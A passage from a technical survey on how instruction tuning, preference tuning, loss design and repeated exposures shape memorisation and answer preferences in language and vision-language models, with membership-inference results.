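Zhang, Cai and colleagues (*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, 2025) give the same kind of formula for vision-language models, with the image as part of the input. They use it mainly to design a preference-tuning method, so the following point about similar photographs is an inference. If LLaVA's fixed encoder turns two photographs into nearly the same vectors, the language model receives nearly the same visual tokens for both, and K should be large for the pair.

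An update on the photograph of the black SUV should then raise the probability of its description almost as much for a near-duplicate photograph. The effect should be weaker for a photograph of a different car park, and small for one of a beach, except on the general style of the opening. If this is right, a model can show an apparent preference for the reference answer with an image it never trained on. The prediction is easy to test with images of increasing similarity to a training image, as long as the question is held fixed, because it also affects K.

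### Preference tuning follows a different course

Ren and Sutherland's best-known result concerns preference tuning, not instruction tuning. Preference tuning is a later stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down. Pushing an answer down reverses the gradient, so the rejected token's score falls and every other token's score rises in proportion to its probability. The most likely of those other tokens therefore gains the most.

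If four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, one downward update of step size 1 on the last token changes them to 0.71, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.01. The two middle tokens lose probability even though only the last was rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely and the distribution was already peaked.

In their DPO experiments, the probabilities of almost all the answers they tracked eventually fell, including the preferred ones. Over eight epochs, the average log probability of the most likely token choices rose from −113 to −63, faster than that of the reference answers rose during supervised tuning. More epochs of supervised tuning beforehand made the later fall steeper. As a remedy, they trained on both the preferred and the rejected answers in the supervised stage, so that the rejected ones were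 more likely when DPO began. With ChatGPT as judge, this version won 47 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary one before DPO and 69 per cent after four epochs. With Claude 3 as judge, it won 60 per cent after four epochs. The improvement fits their explanation, but the win rates measure answer quality and are only indirect evidence of how the probabilities moved.

Supervised tuning concentrates probability on the reference answer, while the part of DPO that lowers the probability of rejected answers concentrates it on whatever output was already most likely, which need not be a training answer. A peaked distribution in a model trained with both is therefore weak evidence that the model memorised its instruction data. DPO may also have lowered the probability of an answer that supervised tuning raised. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same analysis to GRPO, a form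 of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the effective step size differs from token to token and the model generates new training answers at every iteration, so it is even harder to trace a final probability back to one instruction sample.

### What happens when the loss changes

If the cross-entropy gradient causes the concentration, a different gradient should produce less of it. Li and colleagues tested this with a method they call GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation). Their first sketch lowers only the most likely wrong token and stops as soon as the target is the most likely token. In the example with four wordings it would make no update at all, because "is" starts level with the others. The version they actually trained is less abrupt. It replaces the probabilities in the gradient with a sharpened copy,

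qⱼ ∝ pⱼ^(1/β), with β = 0.7

Once the target is the most likely token, its share of q is larger than its share of p, so the updates shrink sooner. Unlikely tokens also lose less probability than under cross-entropy. Starting again from four equally likely wordings, four updates with this gradient raise the probability of "is" to 0.733, compared with 0.804 under cross-entropy.

Li and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, for three epochs on about 61,000 question-answer pairs. On 1,000 held-out examples, the average entropy of the model's predictions was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. Cross-entropy with weight decay gave 0.41, and with random noise added to the model's inputs it gave 0.43. The quality of single answers barely changed (a score of 24.5 against 24.9 in chat, and 32.7 against 32.6 in programming). With 100 attempts at each programming problem, GEM's success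 rate was 82.5 per cent, against 75.5 per cent for cross-entropy, as one would expect if its attempts varied more. Training took about 24 GPU-hours with either loss. GEM needed about 2 GB of extra memory, while the rest of training can use more than 100 GB.

These results support the idea that the form of the gradient matters, but ordinary tuning reduced diversity less than the entropy figures might suggest. Li and colleagues collected 32 answers to each of 100 questions from the original model and each tuned model, then scored the answers' diversity on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 73.6, the cross-entropy model 71.1 and the GEM model 75.4. The original model had five worked examples in its prompt, which may have narrowed its answers and hidden part of the drop after cross-entropy tuning. These scores measure diversity in general, and the entropy measurements used held-out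 examples, so neither establishes how much GEM reduces the preference for a particular training answer over an equally good one.

Rewarding high entropy works less well. When Li and colleagues added such a reward to cross-entropy, the model began to insert meaningless fragments into otherwise normal sentences. The reward acts most strongly on the least likely tokens, and in a vocabulary of 128,000 most of those are nonsense in any given context. A developer wants to preserve the probability of "shows" and "depicts" without also preserving that of "elephant", but a plain entropy reward does not distinguish between them.

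In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) later proved that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy on scores divided by a temperature β. With only one answer for each question, both losses are therefore smallest when that answer has all the probability. GEM leads to a flatter distribution because fine-tuning stops well before that point, but enough repetition could still produce a strong preference for that answer.

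Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU, combines GEM with a weight from focal loss, which reduces updates on tokens the model already predicts well. With the focal setting γ = 2, the weight is about 1.08 at a probability of 0.25 and 0.03 at 0.9. That should slow the late rise in per-token probability from 0.9 to 0.99, which takes a 50-token description from rare to likely. They report more varied output than with standard tuning across several models, while keeping quality high. They designed the loss to preserve rare patterns and earlier knowledge, so an effect on memorised answers is plausible but still has to be measured.

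Work on vision-language models has mostly changed the loss for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B with an extra penalty based on slightly wrong answers, and found higher entropy than with standard supervised tuning, without a loss of caption quality. They say the penalty keeps wrong answers from becoming too unlikely, but the formula they print penalises the model when those answers are too likely. This makes it hard to tell which mechanism raised the entropy, so the result adds little to the case for the gradient explanation.

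Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, made a simpler change. Their method, LIT, trains the model to predict the question from the image, as well as the answer:

L = −log P(question | image) − log P(answer | image, question)

The researchers left out role markers and stock phrases in the questions because these have nothing to do with the picture. They wanted the model to learn more from each item and rely more on the image. They trained five models, including the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, on the usual training data. Training slowed by less than 1 per cent, from 0.334 to 0.331 steps per second.

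On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, LIT gave an average relative improvement of 5.6 per cent over 16 benchmarks. General question answering improved by only 0.7 per cent and captioning by 11.5 per cent, and most of the captioning gain came from one benchmark, RefCOCO, which rose by 42 per cent. On a smaller model with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, LIT gave slightly higher answer loss than standard tuning on training questions but lower loss on new datasets, which is consistent with less memorisation.

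The evidence is still indirect. The training questions came from VQAv2, where most answers are very short and leave little room for a preference between wordings. The new questions came from other datasets, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with differences in the material. Zhou and colleagues also replaced the image with random noise to measure how much it helped the model predict the answer, and found that the image contributed 9 per cent more with LIT. Closer attention to the image could reduce reliance on stock phrases, but it could equally strengthen the link between one photograph and its reference answer. Because LIT also makes the question a training target, the model might memorise the wording of unusual questions.

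## Why repetition keeps an answer in memory

After the model trains on the car-park description, updates on other answers can partly undo its preference for the description's wording. A second exposure adds to the remaining preference and restores some of what those updates removed. Further exposures add less as the reference answer becomes more likely, but they are still needed to restore what other updates remove for as long as the model trains on other material.

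The detailed evidence that repetition keeps an answer in memory comes from text-only models, much of it from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. It is fairly safe to assume that the effects of repeated exposures also add up in vision-language models, since instruction tuning uses the same kind of loss and update. We can only infer that training on other images and answers weakens a model's preference for an answer in the same way, and any estimate of how many exposures that preference needs to survive is also an inference.

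### Splitting up a change in loss

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, calculated how each part of an update changes the loss on one chosen text. Every sequence in the training batch contributes a part. Weight decay contributes another, and so does momentum, the running average of earlier gradients that the optimiser carries forward. For each part,

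change in loss on the text = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is how steeply the text's loss changes as the parameters move. Update size is how far this part moves them. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between that movement and the direction that would lower the text's loss fastest. It is 1 if the two directions agree, 0 if the movement leaves the loss unchanged, and negative if the movement raises the loss. This formula is exact because it averages the gradient along the whole path from the old parameters to the new ones, whereas Ren and Sutherland's formula in the last section is an approximation for small updates.

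Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a text has a sensitivity of 2 and every update has a size of 0.05. An exposure with an alignment of 0.35 lowers the loss on the text by 2 × 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.035. If each later update on other data has an alignment of −0.01, it raises that loss by 0.001, so 35 of them cancel the effect of the exposure. If their alignment is zero, they leave the loss unchanged and the model doesn't forget the text.

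### What other data does to a memorised text

Eichin and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published the training data and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They focused on the version with 1 billion parameters and checked five others, from 160 million to 6.9 billion. They counted a text as memorised if the model, given the text's first 32 tokens, wrote the next 32 exactly under greedy decoding. They compared four groups of 32 texts, leaving out code and text that repeats itself.

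| Group | Copies in the training data | Memorised | Alignment with its own update | Alignment with other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | more than 5 | yes | 0.3 to 0.4 | negative |
| Recollected | 5 or fewer | yes | about 0.25 | near zero |
| Duplicated controls | more than 5 | no | about 0.18 | near zero |
| Rare controls | 5 or fewer | no | about 0.18 | near zero |

Sensitivity and update size followed similar courses in all four groups, so the groups differed most clearly in alignment. Each exposure helped the recited texts most, but they were also the only texts that other data worked against. The other data helped them slightly until step 128, but from step 256 the alignment was negative and kept falling until the end of training. Weight decay also worked against them. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited texts need many copies because training on other data keeps overwriting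 them.

Part of that pull could be a result of memorisation rather than a reason for the copies. Once the loss on a text is close to its minimum, most changes to the parameters can only raise it. This would explain why the duplicated controls, which the model never memorised, showed no such pull, but not why the recollected texts didn't show it either.

Much of the learning and forgetting happens in the lower layers, nearest the input. Memorised texts were most sensitive to changes in these layers and aligned best with their own updates there, and the pull on recited texts was strongest in layers 0 to 3. As a check, Eichin and colleagues set the parameters with the largest measured contributions to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, removing about 20 in every million parameters outside the embeddings stopped verbatim reproduction and only slightly raised loss on the controls. Disabling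 a single attention head (a unit that passes information between positions in the text) also removed most verbatim reproduction in models up to that size, but no single head they tried did so in larger models.

Visual tokens first mix with the words of the question in the lower layers of LLaVA's language model, so those layers may seem a natural place to look for memorised answers. Eichin and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to vision.

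The exposures in this study were also simulations. At each checkpoint, the researchers added a text to a batch of 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data and calculated the update that would follow. Pythia's developers didn't release the optimiser's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues used 256 further sequences to estimate how it would scale the gradients, and left out momentum. This omission matters because, with Pythia's settings, a gradient has only a tenth of its effect at its own step and the rest over later steps. The alignment figures therefore describe an exposure's immediate effect, and its total effect could differ. The samples are also small. When the researchers repeated the 32-token test, 10 to 20 per cent of the supposedly memorised texts failed it, probably because of small numerical differences between machines.

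The measurements have some predictive value. At step 10,000, a simple classifier using only the current loss separated memorised texts from controls with 84.4 per cent accuracy, and adding the decomposition raised this to 90.6 per cent.

### Why some rare texts need no repetition

Eichin and colleagues explain the recollected texts by the near-zero alignment in the table. In their account, the model stores these texts in directions that other updates barely affect, so it needs little retraining to retain them.

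Some of these texts may have been easy to predict from the start. Their average loss was already lower than the controls' at step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. If the copies are spread at random, fewer than one in ten of these texts would have appeared at all by then, so most of that early advantage must come from other text that resembles them. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for researchers to study how models change during training, similarly argues that when a model appears to have memorised a text from a single exposure, it is often rebuilding a template or a common pattern.

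Repetition also appears to contribute to memorisation during fine-tuning. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) tuned text-only models for one epoch on a million sequences from each of six sources. They gave the tuned model 50 tokens, checked whether it wrote the next 50 exactly, and excluded anything the original model could already reproduce. For Pythia-1.4B, the share of memorised sequences ranged from 0.015 per cent for general web text to 4.59 per cent for a collection of company emails. Some text was repeated even within the single epoch, and Borkar and colleagues attribute much of the memorisation in emails and chats to duplicates and templates.

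Measurements on the original model could also predict which sequences it would memorise. These measurements, which included how far one gradient step on a sequence lowers the loss on that sequence, gave AUCs from 0.90 to 0.999 across the six sources, even with near-duplicates removed from the test. Some memorised sequences had a low loss from the start. Others had a high initial loss that fell sharply after one step. A third group was the hardest to predict because its loss started high and fell slowly.

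Once the model has learned GPT-4's style, a GPT-4 description of an ordinary photograph is probably an easy sequence. A single exposure might then be enough for the model to reproduce the description verbatim, with only a small counterfactual gap.

### How many copies it takes

The standard early measurement comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which tested the GPT-Neo models, of up to 6 billion parameters, on texts with between 2 and 900 copies in the training data. A text counted as extractable if the model wrote its last 50 tokens exactly, given the tokens before them. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the extractable share by about the same number of percentage points. The models did reproduce some texts with only a few copies, but rarely.

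Most of these completions came from memory rather than good guessing. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed 40 per cent of the test texts, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on different data, completed about 6 per cent of the same texts. Longer prompts also led to more reproduction, with the largest model reproducing 33 per cent of texts from 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent from 450. It's hard to say what length of text prompt an image and a short question would be equivalent to.

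Carlini and colleagues could only study duplicates that were already in the training data. Text that people copy often, such as legal boilerplate, tends to be more predictable, so the effects of repetition and predictability are mixed. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by inserting each text into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. Its models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The table gives the AUC for the models trained on 500 billion tokens, with the model's loss on a text as the membership score.

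| Copies | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model trained without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.506 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.557 | 0.499 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 0.928 | 0.486 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.516 |

The last column shows how much the result can vary by chance. For book passages, the same check gave 0.522 for the single-copy group and 0.545 for the 256-copy group, although that model had trained on none of them. An AUC of 0.539 after one exposure is therefore almost no evidence of memorisation, but the larger model's result after 64 copies leaves almost no doubt.

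In another experiment, which comes close to testing response preference, Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, inserted a randomly chosen sentence from each pair into the training data, and checked which one the trained model gave a higher probability. From about four copies, the model tended to assign higher probability to the inserted wording. Exact reproduction took more copies. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on Wikipedia passages differed significantly at four copies, but verbatim continuations became more common only at 16.

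These counts don't transfer directly to instruction tuning. With the number of copies fixed, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion, so the size of the rest of the dataset matters. Hubble's 500 billion tokens are about 244 million training sequences, whereas LLaVA's instruction set has 158,000 samples. One exposure is therefore more than 1,500 times as large a share of LLaVA's tuning data, which suggests that fewer copies would be enough for memorisation. However, fine-tuning usually takes smaller steps, which would tend to increase the number of copies needed.

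Memorisation can depend on which other items are in the dataset as well as how many there are. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails, some of which had a secret four-digit code in the target answer. They ranked the true code by probability among all 10,000 possible codes. When the training set for Qwen3-1.7B also contained codes with up to 64 exposures, codes with two exposures ranked well above chance. When every code had two exposures, they ranked no better than chance. The heavily repeated emails may have taught the model the general pattern of linking each sender to a particular code, which would make the rarer codes easier to learn.

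Wei and colleagues found little such interference, but they looked for it between different kinds of text, such as book passages and biographies. Schwarzschild and colleagues found it among items of the same kind, a situation closer to that of an instruction set with thousands of similar image descriptions.

Repetition can also fail altogether. When the email in the prompt already contained the code, models learned to copy it and, even after many exposures, could not recall it once the researchers removed it from the prompt. This suggests that repetition would do little to store the colour of the SUV in the car-park photograph, because the model can read the colour from the picture. The model can learn to write "is" rather than "shows" only from training, because nothing in the picture favours either word.

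### Forgetting between exposures

Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-parameter models with the inserted texts appearing only during one half or one quarter of training. They measured memorisation of the texts with 256 copies at checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Memorisation rose while the copies were appearing, peaked after the last one, and then decayed. When all 256 copies appeared in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised the texts.

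This seems to conflict with Eichin and colleagues, who found that Pythia could predict more than 80 per cent of the tokens in its memorised texts by step 10,000, early in training. But the recited texts in that study presumably kept recurring afterwards, and the study counted texts as memorised only if the finished model could reproduce them, which excluded any that Pythia learned early and then lost.

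*FOREVER* (2026) studied training on one task after another and found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters lost performance on earlier tasks about seven times as fast early in new training as it did later. The study measured loss on whole tasks, so a single answer could follow a different curve. If single answers follow the same pattern, even a short gap between exposures removes much of the model's preference for the answer, and each further increase in the gap removes less.

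*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes the effect of repetition using a memorisation window, the amount of further training over which a model retains what it learned from a sample. Another exposure well within the window is largely redundant. One near the end refreshes the information as it fades, and if the exposure comes later, the model has to relearn part of it. The paper is concerned with efficient training rather than privacy, and an exposure it treats as redundant can still strengthen the model's preference for one wording over another.

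In LLaVA's three epochs, an average of about 158,000 other samples separate one exposure to a triple from the next. If the order is reshuffled for each epoch, the gap can range from almost nothing to nearly two epochs. The model could therefore end up preferring the answer in one triple much more strongly than the answer in another, even after the same number of exposures to each.

How much the model forgets also depends on its spare capacity and on the learning rate. Marek and Cho (2026) found this with text models in *Forgetting in Language Models*. A model trained close to saturation could learn new information only by overwriting old information. When a model had spare capacity, a low learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model needed many more steps to learn the new task.

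### Recall after each epoch

In *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, Suslov (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small text-only model, on 155,844 question-answer pairs about 1,000 fictional people, with the loss computed only on the answers. This is closer to instruction tuning than pretraining is. After each epoch, the model answered the same 384 training questions to test its recall. The last column below converts the mean loss into an average probability per token.

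| Epoch | Exact answers | Mean training loss | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.97% | 0.1293 | 0.879 |
| 2 | 98.96% | 0.0052 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 99.48% | 0.0026 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 98.70% | 0.0016 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.0010 | 0.999 |

The 93 per cent recall in the first row comes after the model has seen the facts more than once. Each question appears once per epoch, but the facts recur in different combinations. For instance, a person's birth year is part of the answer to about 36 questions, so the model has trained on it about 36 times by the end of the first epoch. About two thirds of the test questions also needed only a yes or a no, which a model can guess correctly half the time. The dip in the fourth epoch amounts to three questions in a single training run, too few to count as forgetting.

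The loss column shows more clearly than the share of exact answers how strongly the model prefers the trained answer. Between the second and fifth epochs, the share of exact answers rose by only one percentage point, while the loss fell to a fifth of its value. If every token had the average probability from the second epoch, a 50-token answer would have a probability of about 0.77. With the fifth epoch's average, it would be about 0.95. Repetition therefore keeps concentrating probability on the trained answer after exact recall has almost reached its maximum.

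In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) measured the gap between the scores of Pythia-2.8B's two most likely tokens. The gap averaged 8.79 on memorised text and 2.01 on other training text. At temperature 1, a gap of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as likely as the runner-up, and a gap of 2.01 makes it about 7 times as likely. At temperature 2, the ratios are still about 81 and 3. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of memorisation, because the researchers didn't match the two sets for predictability, and text that the model reproduces exactly is likely to have large gaps anyway.

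### Does instruction data last because it comes last?

Instruction tuning comes after pretraining, so less training follows that could weaken its effects. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that models readily reproduce data from supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, and that simple text matching would miss at least nine tenths of the recoverable data. This is consistent with models retaining later data better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training order. Instruction datasets also tend to be smaller and are sometimes repeated over several epochs, and either factor could produce the same result.

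Wei and colleagues' timing experiment is a better test because it kept the texts and the numbers of copies the same. Inserting the copies in the last quarter of training produced more memorisation than spreading them over the whole run, and inserting them in the first quarter produced almost none. This happened even though the learning rate falls during training, which makes late updates smaller. Schwarzschild and colleagues found the same tendency in fine-tuning, where a few very late exposures to a code could leave a stronger trace than many more exposures earlier.

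Training order therefore has its own effect, at least in text models. It is a weaker reason to expect memorised instruction data in current vision-language models, because instruction tuning is often not the last training stage. For example, the later stages of Qwen3-VL's training could weaken a preference for one reference answer, although a stage that rewards similar answers might preserve it.

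Even when instruction tuning is the last training stage, the model sees most of its items before training ends. LLaVA-1.5, for example, is tuned for one epoch on about 665,000 samples, so an early item is followed by hundreds of thousands of others. Comparing early and late items from one such run, with their positions assigned at random, would measure how order affects image-conditioned answers without changing the number of exposures. The learning rate would have to be held constant, because otherwise late items would get smaller updates than early ones.

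## Repeating one example compared with varying it

A duplicate in a text dataset is a second copy of the same string, but in image data the picture, the question and the answer can each recur without the others. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, ran the closest controlled test of what difference this makes. They invented 100 people and trained a vision-language model to name them. In some runs the model trained on the same picture of each person in every epoch, and in others on a new picture each time.

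### A hundred invented people

Each person has a name, a three-digit favourite number and a set of attributes such as hairstyle, clothes and background. An image generator, Imagen 3, produced 101 pictures of each person, and a language model, Gemini 2.0, wrote 101 matching descriptions. Wen and colleagues kept one picture and one description per person for testing. They trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model, with low-rank adapters (LoRA). This cheap form of fine-tuning leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

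W = W₀ + BA

B and A are narrow matrices, so together they hold far fewer numbers than W₀.

The model received a picture or a description, plus a question asking for the person's name, which was the target. Runs lasted from 1 to 100 epochs. With 100 items and 16 items per update, an epoch took six or seven updates. After a given number of epochs, each name had been the target the same number of times whether the picture stayed the same or changed, so the two kinds of run differed only in how varied the inputs were.

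When training repeated the same picture, accuracy on the held-out picture rose until about 25 epochs and then fell. With a single description per person, accuracy on the held-out description kept rising. Using a new picture in every epoch prevented the decline and gave high accuracy, and using a new description in every epoch brought accuracy close to 100 per cent.

Wen and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. This could happen because the model can lower its training loss by using anything in the picture that helps to predict the name. Some details, such as red hair and a pink shirt, appear in every picture of that person, while others, such as the angle of the head or a fold in the shirt, may appear in only one. If the model always trains on the same picture, the loss does not distinguish between these two kinds of detail, and over later epochs the model can rely increasingly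 on details that the held-out picture lacks. If the picture varies, so do the incidental details, and their effects partly cancel. A description contains less incidental detail than a photograph, which may be why repeating a description did less harm.

The published accuracies are all for held-out inputs, so the decline doesn't mean that the model forgot the training picture. It probably still named the person from that picture. Membership inference depends on the difference between the model's performance on the training picture and on a held-out one, because a model that can name someone from the first but not the second has retained something about the first. Varying the training pictures should strengthen the model's knowledge of the person and weaken the trace of any single picture.

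The study measures recall of names, not preference for a wording. Each question has one correct answer, which the model can't work out from the picture because the name is invented. The car-park photograph, by contrast, has many correct descriptions that a competent model could write without having trained on that image.

The accuracies may be misleading even as a measure of recall, because Wen and colleagues chose names to suit each person's gender and one of eight demographic identities. If the people were spread evenly over the 16 combinations, a model that had learned only which names go with which group would answer correctly about one time in six. The example prompt for the image generator also lists attributes without specifying a particular face, so the model may have learned to recognise a combination of hair, clothes and setting rather than a face.

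### Pictures, descriptions and stray numbers

The model could also name people from the kind of input it hadn't trained on, but much less reliably. In a follow-up experiment whose training data also included the favourite numbers, models trained on pictures named everyone correctly from held-out pictures and 62 to 68 per cent of people from descriptions. Models trained on descriptions named everyone from held-out descriptions but only 35 or 36 per cent from pictures.

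Using new inputs in every epoch raised accuracy on both pictures and descriptions, as did increasing model size from 4 billion parameters to 12 or 27 billion. Neither change had much effect on how accuracy on the trained kind of input related to accuracy on the other kind, so a given accuracy on the first still went with about the same accuracy on the second. One exception is that recall from the untrained kind kept improving after recall from the trained kind had almost reached its maximum. Adding captioned pictures of other invented people to the training data improved the transfer, but adding captioned photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, did not.

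Wen and colleagues then trained the models on the same people with different names, to try to overwrite the original names. Models that had learned the original names from pictures were only slightly worse at recalling them from pictures after training on new names paired with text descriptions. This suggests that later text-only training might weaken an answer tied to a photograph less than later training on images would, though the test used deliberate relabelling rather than ordinary instruction data.

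Their last experiment comes closer to membership inference. They printed each person's favourite number on the training picture but still trained the model only to give the name. They then put either the right number or another person's number on a test picture and compared the model's loss on the name. The AUC for telling the two cases apart rose from near 0.5 to about 0.70 after 100 epochs, while attempts to make the model state the number almost always failed. The model had therefore stored a detail it never had to predict, though this took many exposures and the signal was still moderate at the end.

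### Detection after more epochs

A different experiment used data closer to ordinary instruction tuning. Researchers studying data auditing took images from ChartQA and DocVQA, two question sets about charts and scanned documents, and split each set at random into members and non-members. They used LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter successor to LLaVA, to describe each image. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA for ten epochs and tried to identify the members using three scores based on token probabilities.

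| Checkpoint | Text that the researchers scored | AUC, charts | AUC, documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early epochs | the model's own description | near 0.5 | near 0.5 |
| Epoch 3 | the reference description | 0.78 to 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Epoch 10 | the model's own description | 0.61 | 0.65 |

More epochs made members easier to recognise from the model's own descriptions, but using the reference description helped more. Testing with it after three epochs gave a higher AUC than testing without it after ten. This would be expected if the model had come to favour the training wording, but not strongly enough to write it out. It also means that the near-chance results in the early epochs reflect the limits of the test more than a lack of memorisation. The paper gives no score for the reference description at epoch 10, so it doesn't show how much the last seven epochs strengthened that preference.

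AUC also rises with more training in other kinds of model, but at very different rates. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested OpenVLA, which controls robots from camera images and instructions. The AUC was 0.50 before fine-tuning, 0.80 after 1,000 training steps and 0.91 after 3,000, then levelled off at 0.92 to 0.93. For the audio model SALMONN-2, *AudioTrace* (2026) reports a smaller rise, from 0.56 to 0.63 over five epochs. In text models that write by filling in masked tokens, the best test in *JUMP* (2026) rose from 0.53 after one epoch to 0.73 after two. The number of epochs alone is therefore a poor guide to how easily a member can be detected.

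### When extra epochs barely change the captions

Repetition can have little effect on images outside the training set. In *ReflectCAP*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) improved a model's captions by adding notes on its usual mistakes to the prompt. In a side experiment, they fine-tuned two models with LoRA for three epochs on 9,647 photographs, using either human captions or captions written with their method.

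The models were tested on a separate set of 400 images. Precision is the share of a caption's statements that are true, and recall is the share of questions about the image that someone could answer from the caption alone. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is shown here out of 100.

| Model | Training captions | Before tuning | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ReflectCAP | 62.7 | 66.4 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
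| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | human | 62.7 | 56.3 | 57.2 | 57.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | ReflectCAP | 59.1 | 64.7 | 64.9 | 63.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | human | 59.1 | 57.7 | 57.2 | 57.4 |

(The paper prints 66.7 for the first Qwen score after one epoch, but its precision and recall give 66.4.)

The models learned most of what they learned about captioning new photographs in the first epoch, which raised or lowered F1 by 1.4 to 6.4 points. The next two epochs together changed it by at most 1.2 points. F1 hides some changes in precision and recall, however. Between the second and third epochs, InternVL's precision with ReflectCAP captions fell from 69.4 to 66.5 while its recall rose slightly.

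The model may still have memorised more in the later epochs, even though its scores stayed flat. Min and colleagues didn't score the training captions, and the model's preference for those could have kept growing, as it did in Suslov's text model after exact recall levelled off. Quality on new material can even get worse as membership detection improves. In *LoRA-Leak* (2025), the loss of text models on held-out text fell and then rose over ten epochs, by which time the best membership test could approach an AUC of 1.

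### Four kinds of repetition

What an extra exposure does to a response preference depends on which parts of the item recur.

If the same image, question and answer recur, every update pushes the model in the same direction, so its preference for the reference wording should keep growing. The single-picture runs and the ten-epoch LLaVA experiment both test this case, but only the LLaVA experiment uses descriptions that could have been worded differently.

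The same image may instead appear again with a new question. Several answers about the car park will mention the SUV and the luggage, so the link between the photograph and those words should get stronger with each question. No single sentence is repeated, however, and the model's preference for the wording of one answer should grow mainly from training on that answer. *DocMIA* (Nguyen, Kerkouche and colleagues, 2025) argues that several questions about one document make a model more likely to memorise its details. That is plausible, but a higher detection rate isn't enough to establish it, because an auditor with several questions can also average several noisy scores, which can improve detection even if the model has memorised no more.

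This problem affects the results in Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026), *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*. They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on a small set of invoices, each with several questions, and tested them after one epoch. For each question, they compared the probability of the reference answer under the tuned model and under versions of the model trained on other invoices, then averaged the results for each document. For real invoices, the test's AUC was about 0.82 on Idefics2 and Qwen2-VL and 0.67 on DeepSeek-VL2. Yet Qwen2-VL answered questions about the invoices it had trained on only slightly better than questions about other invoices, scoring 0.92 against 0.90.

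In a second test, on radiology images, the task was to recognise individual triples, and the same image could appear among both members and non-members with different questions. The AUC was only about 0.58. If scores for different questions were independent and normally distributed, averaging about 20 of them would raise the AUC from 0.58 to 0.82 without any extra memory of the image. Scores for questions about one invoice are unlikely to be independent, so in practice it would take more than 20, and the two datasets differ in other ways too. A fair test would hold the number of questions in the audit fixed and vary only the number used in training.

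*AudioTrace* provides a similar hint for audio. Recordings were easier to recognise when the training data included questions about them as well as captions and transcripts. This evidence has a similar weakness, because the added questions may also have increased the number of times the model trained on each recording.

COCO is the usual example of a dataset with several correct captions per image. Its training set has 118,287 images and 591,753 captions, according to *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024), or about five per image. If a model trains equally often on all five captions for an image, with the same request each time, its loss is lowest when it assigns each caption the same probability, 0.2.

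A model trained on five captions for the same image can still give those five a much higher probability than any other correct caption. If it splits its probability evenly among them, each has a probability of about 0.2. That is about 200 times the probability of a ten-token caption with an average probability of 0.5 per token, which is about 0.001. Varying the caption weakens memorisation when the total number of exposures is fixed, because each caption gets only a fifth of them, but with enough epochs the model could memorise all five. A test that looks for one dominant wording would miss this, because sampling would return each caption only about one time in five.

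*Captured by Captions* (2025) reports that CLIP models memorise unusual images and images with wrong or imprecise captions more than ordinary ones, but this doesn't test the prediction because CLIP doesn't write captions. A direct test would train LLaVA on one caption of an image five times, or on five captions once each, and then compare the probabilities it assigns to captions from both groups with those it assigns to unused captions.

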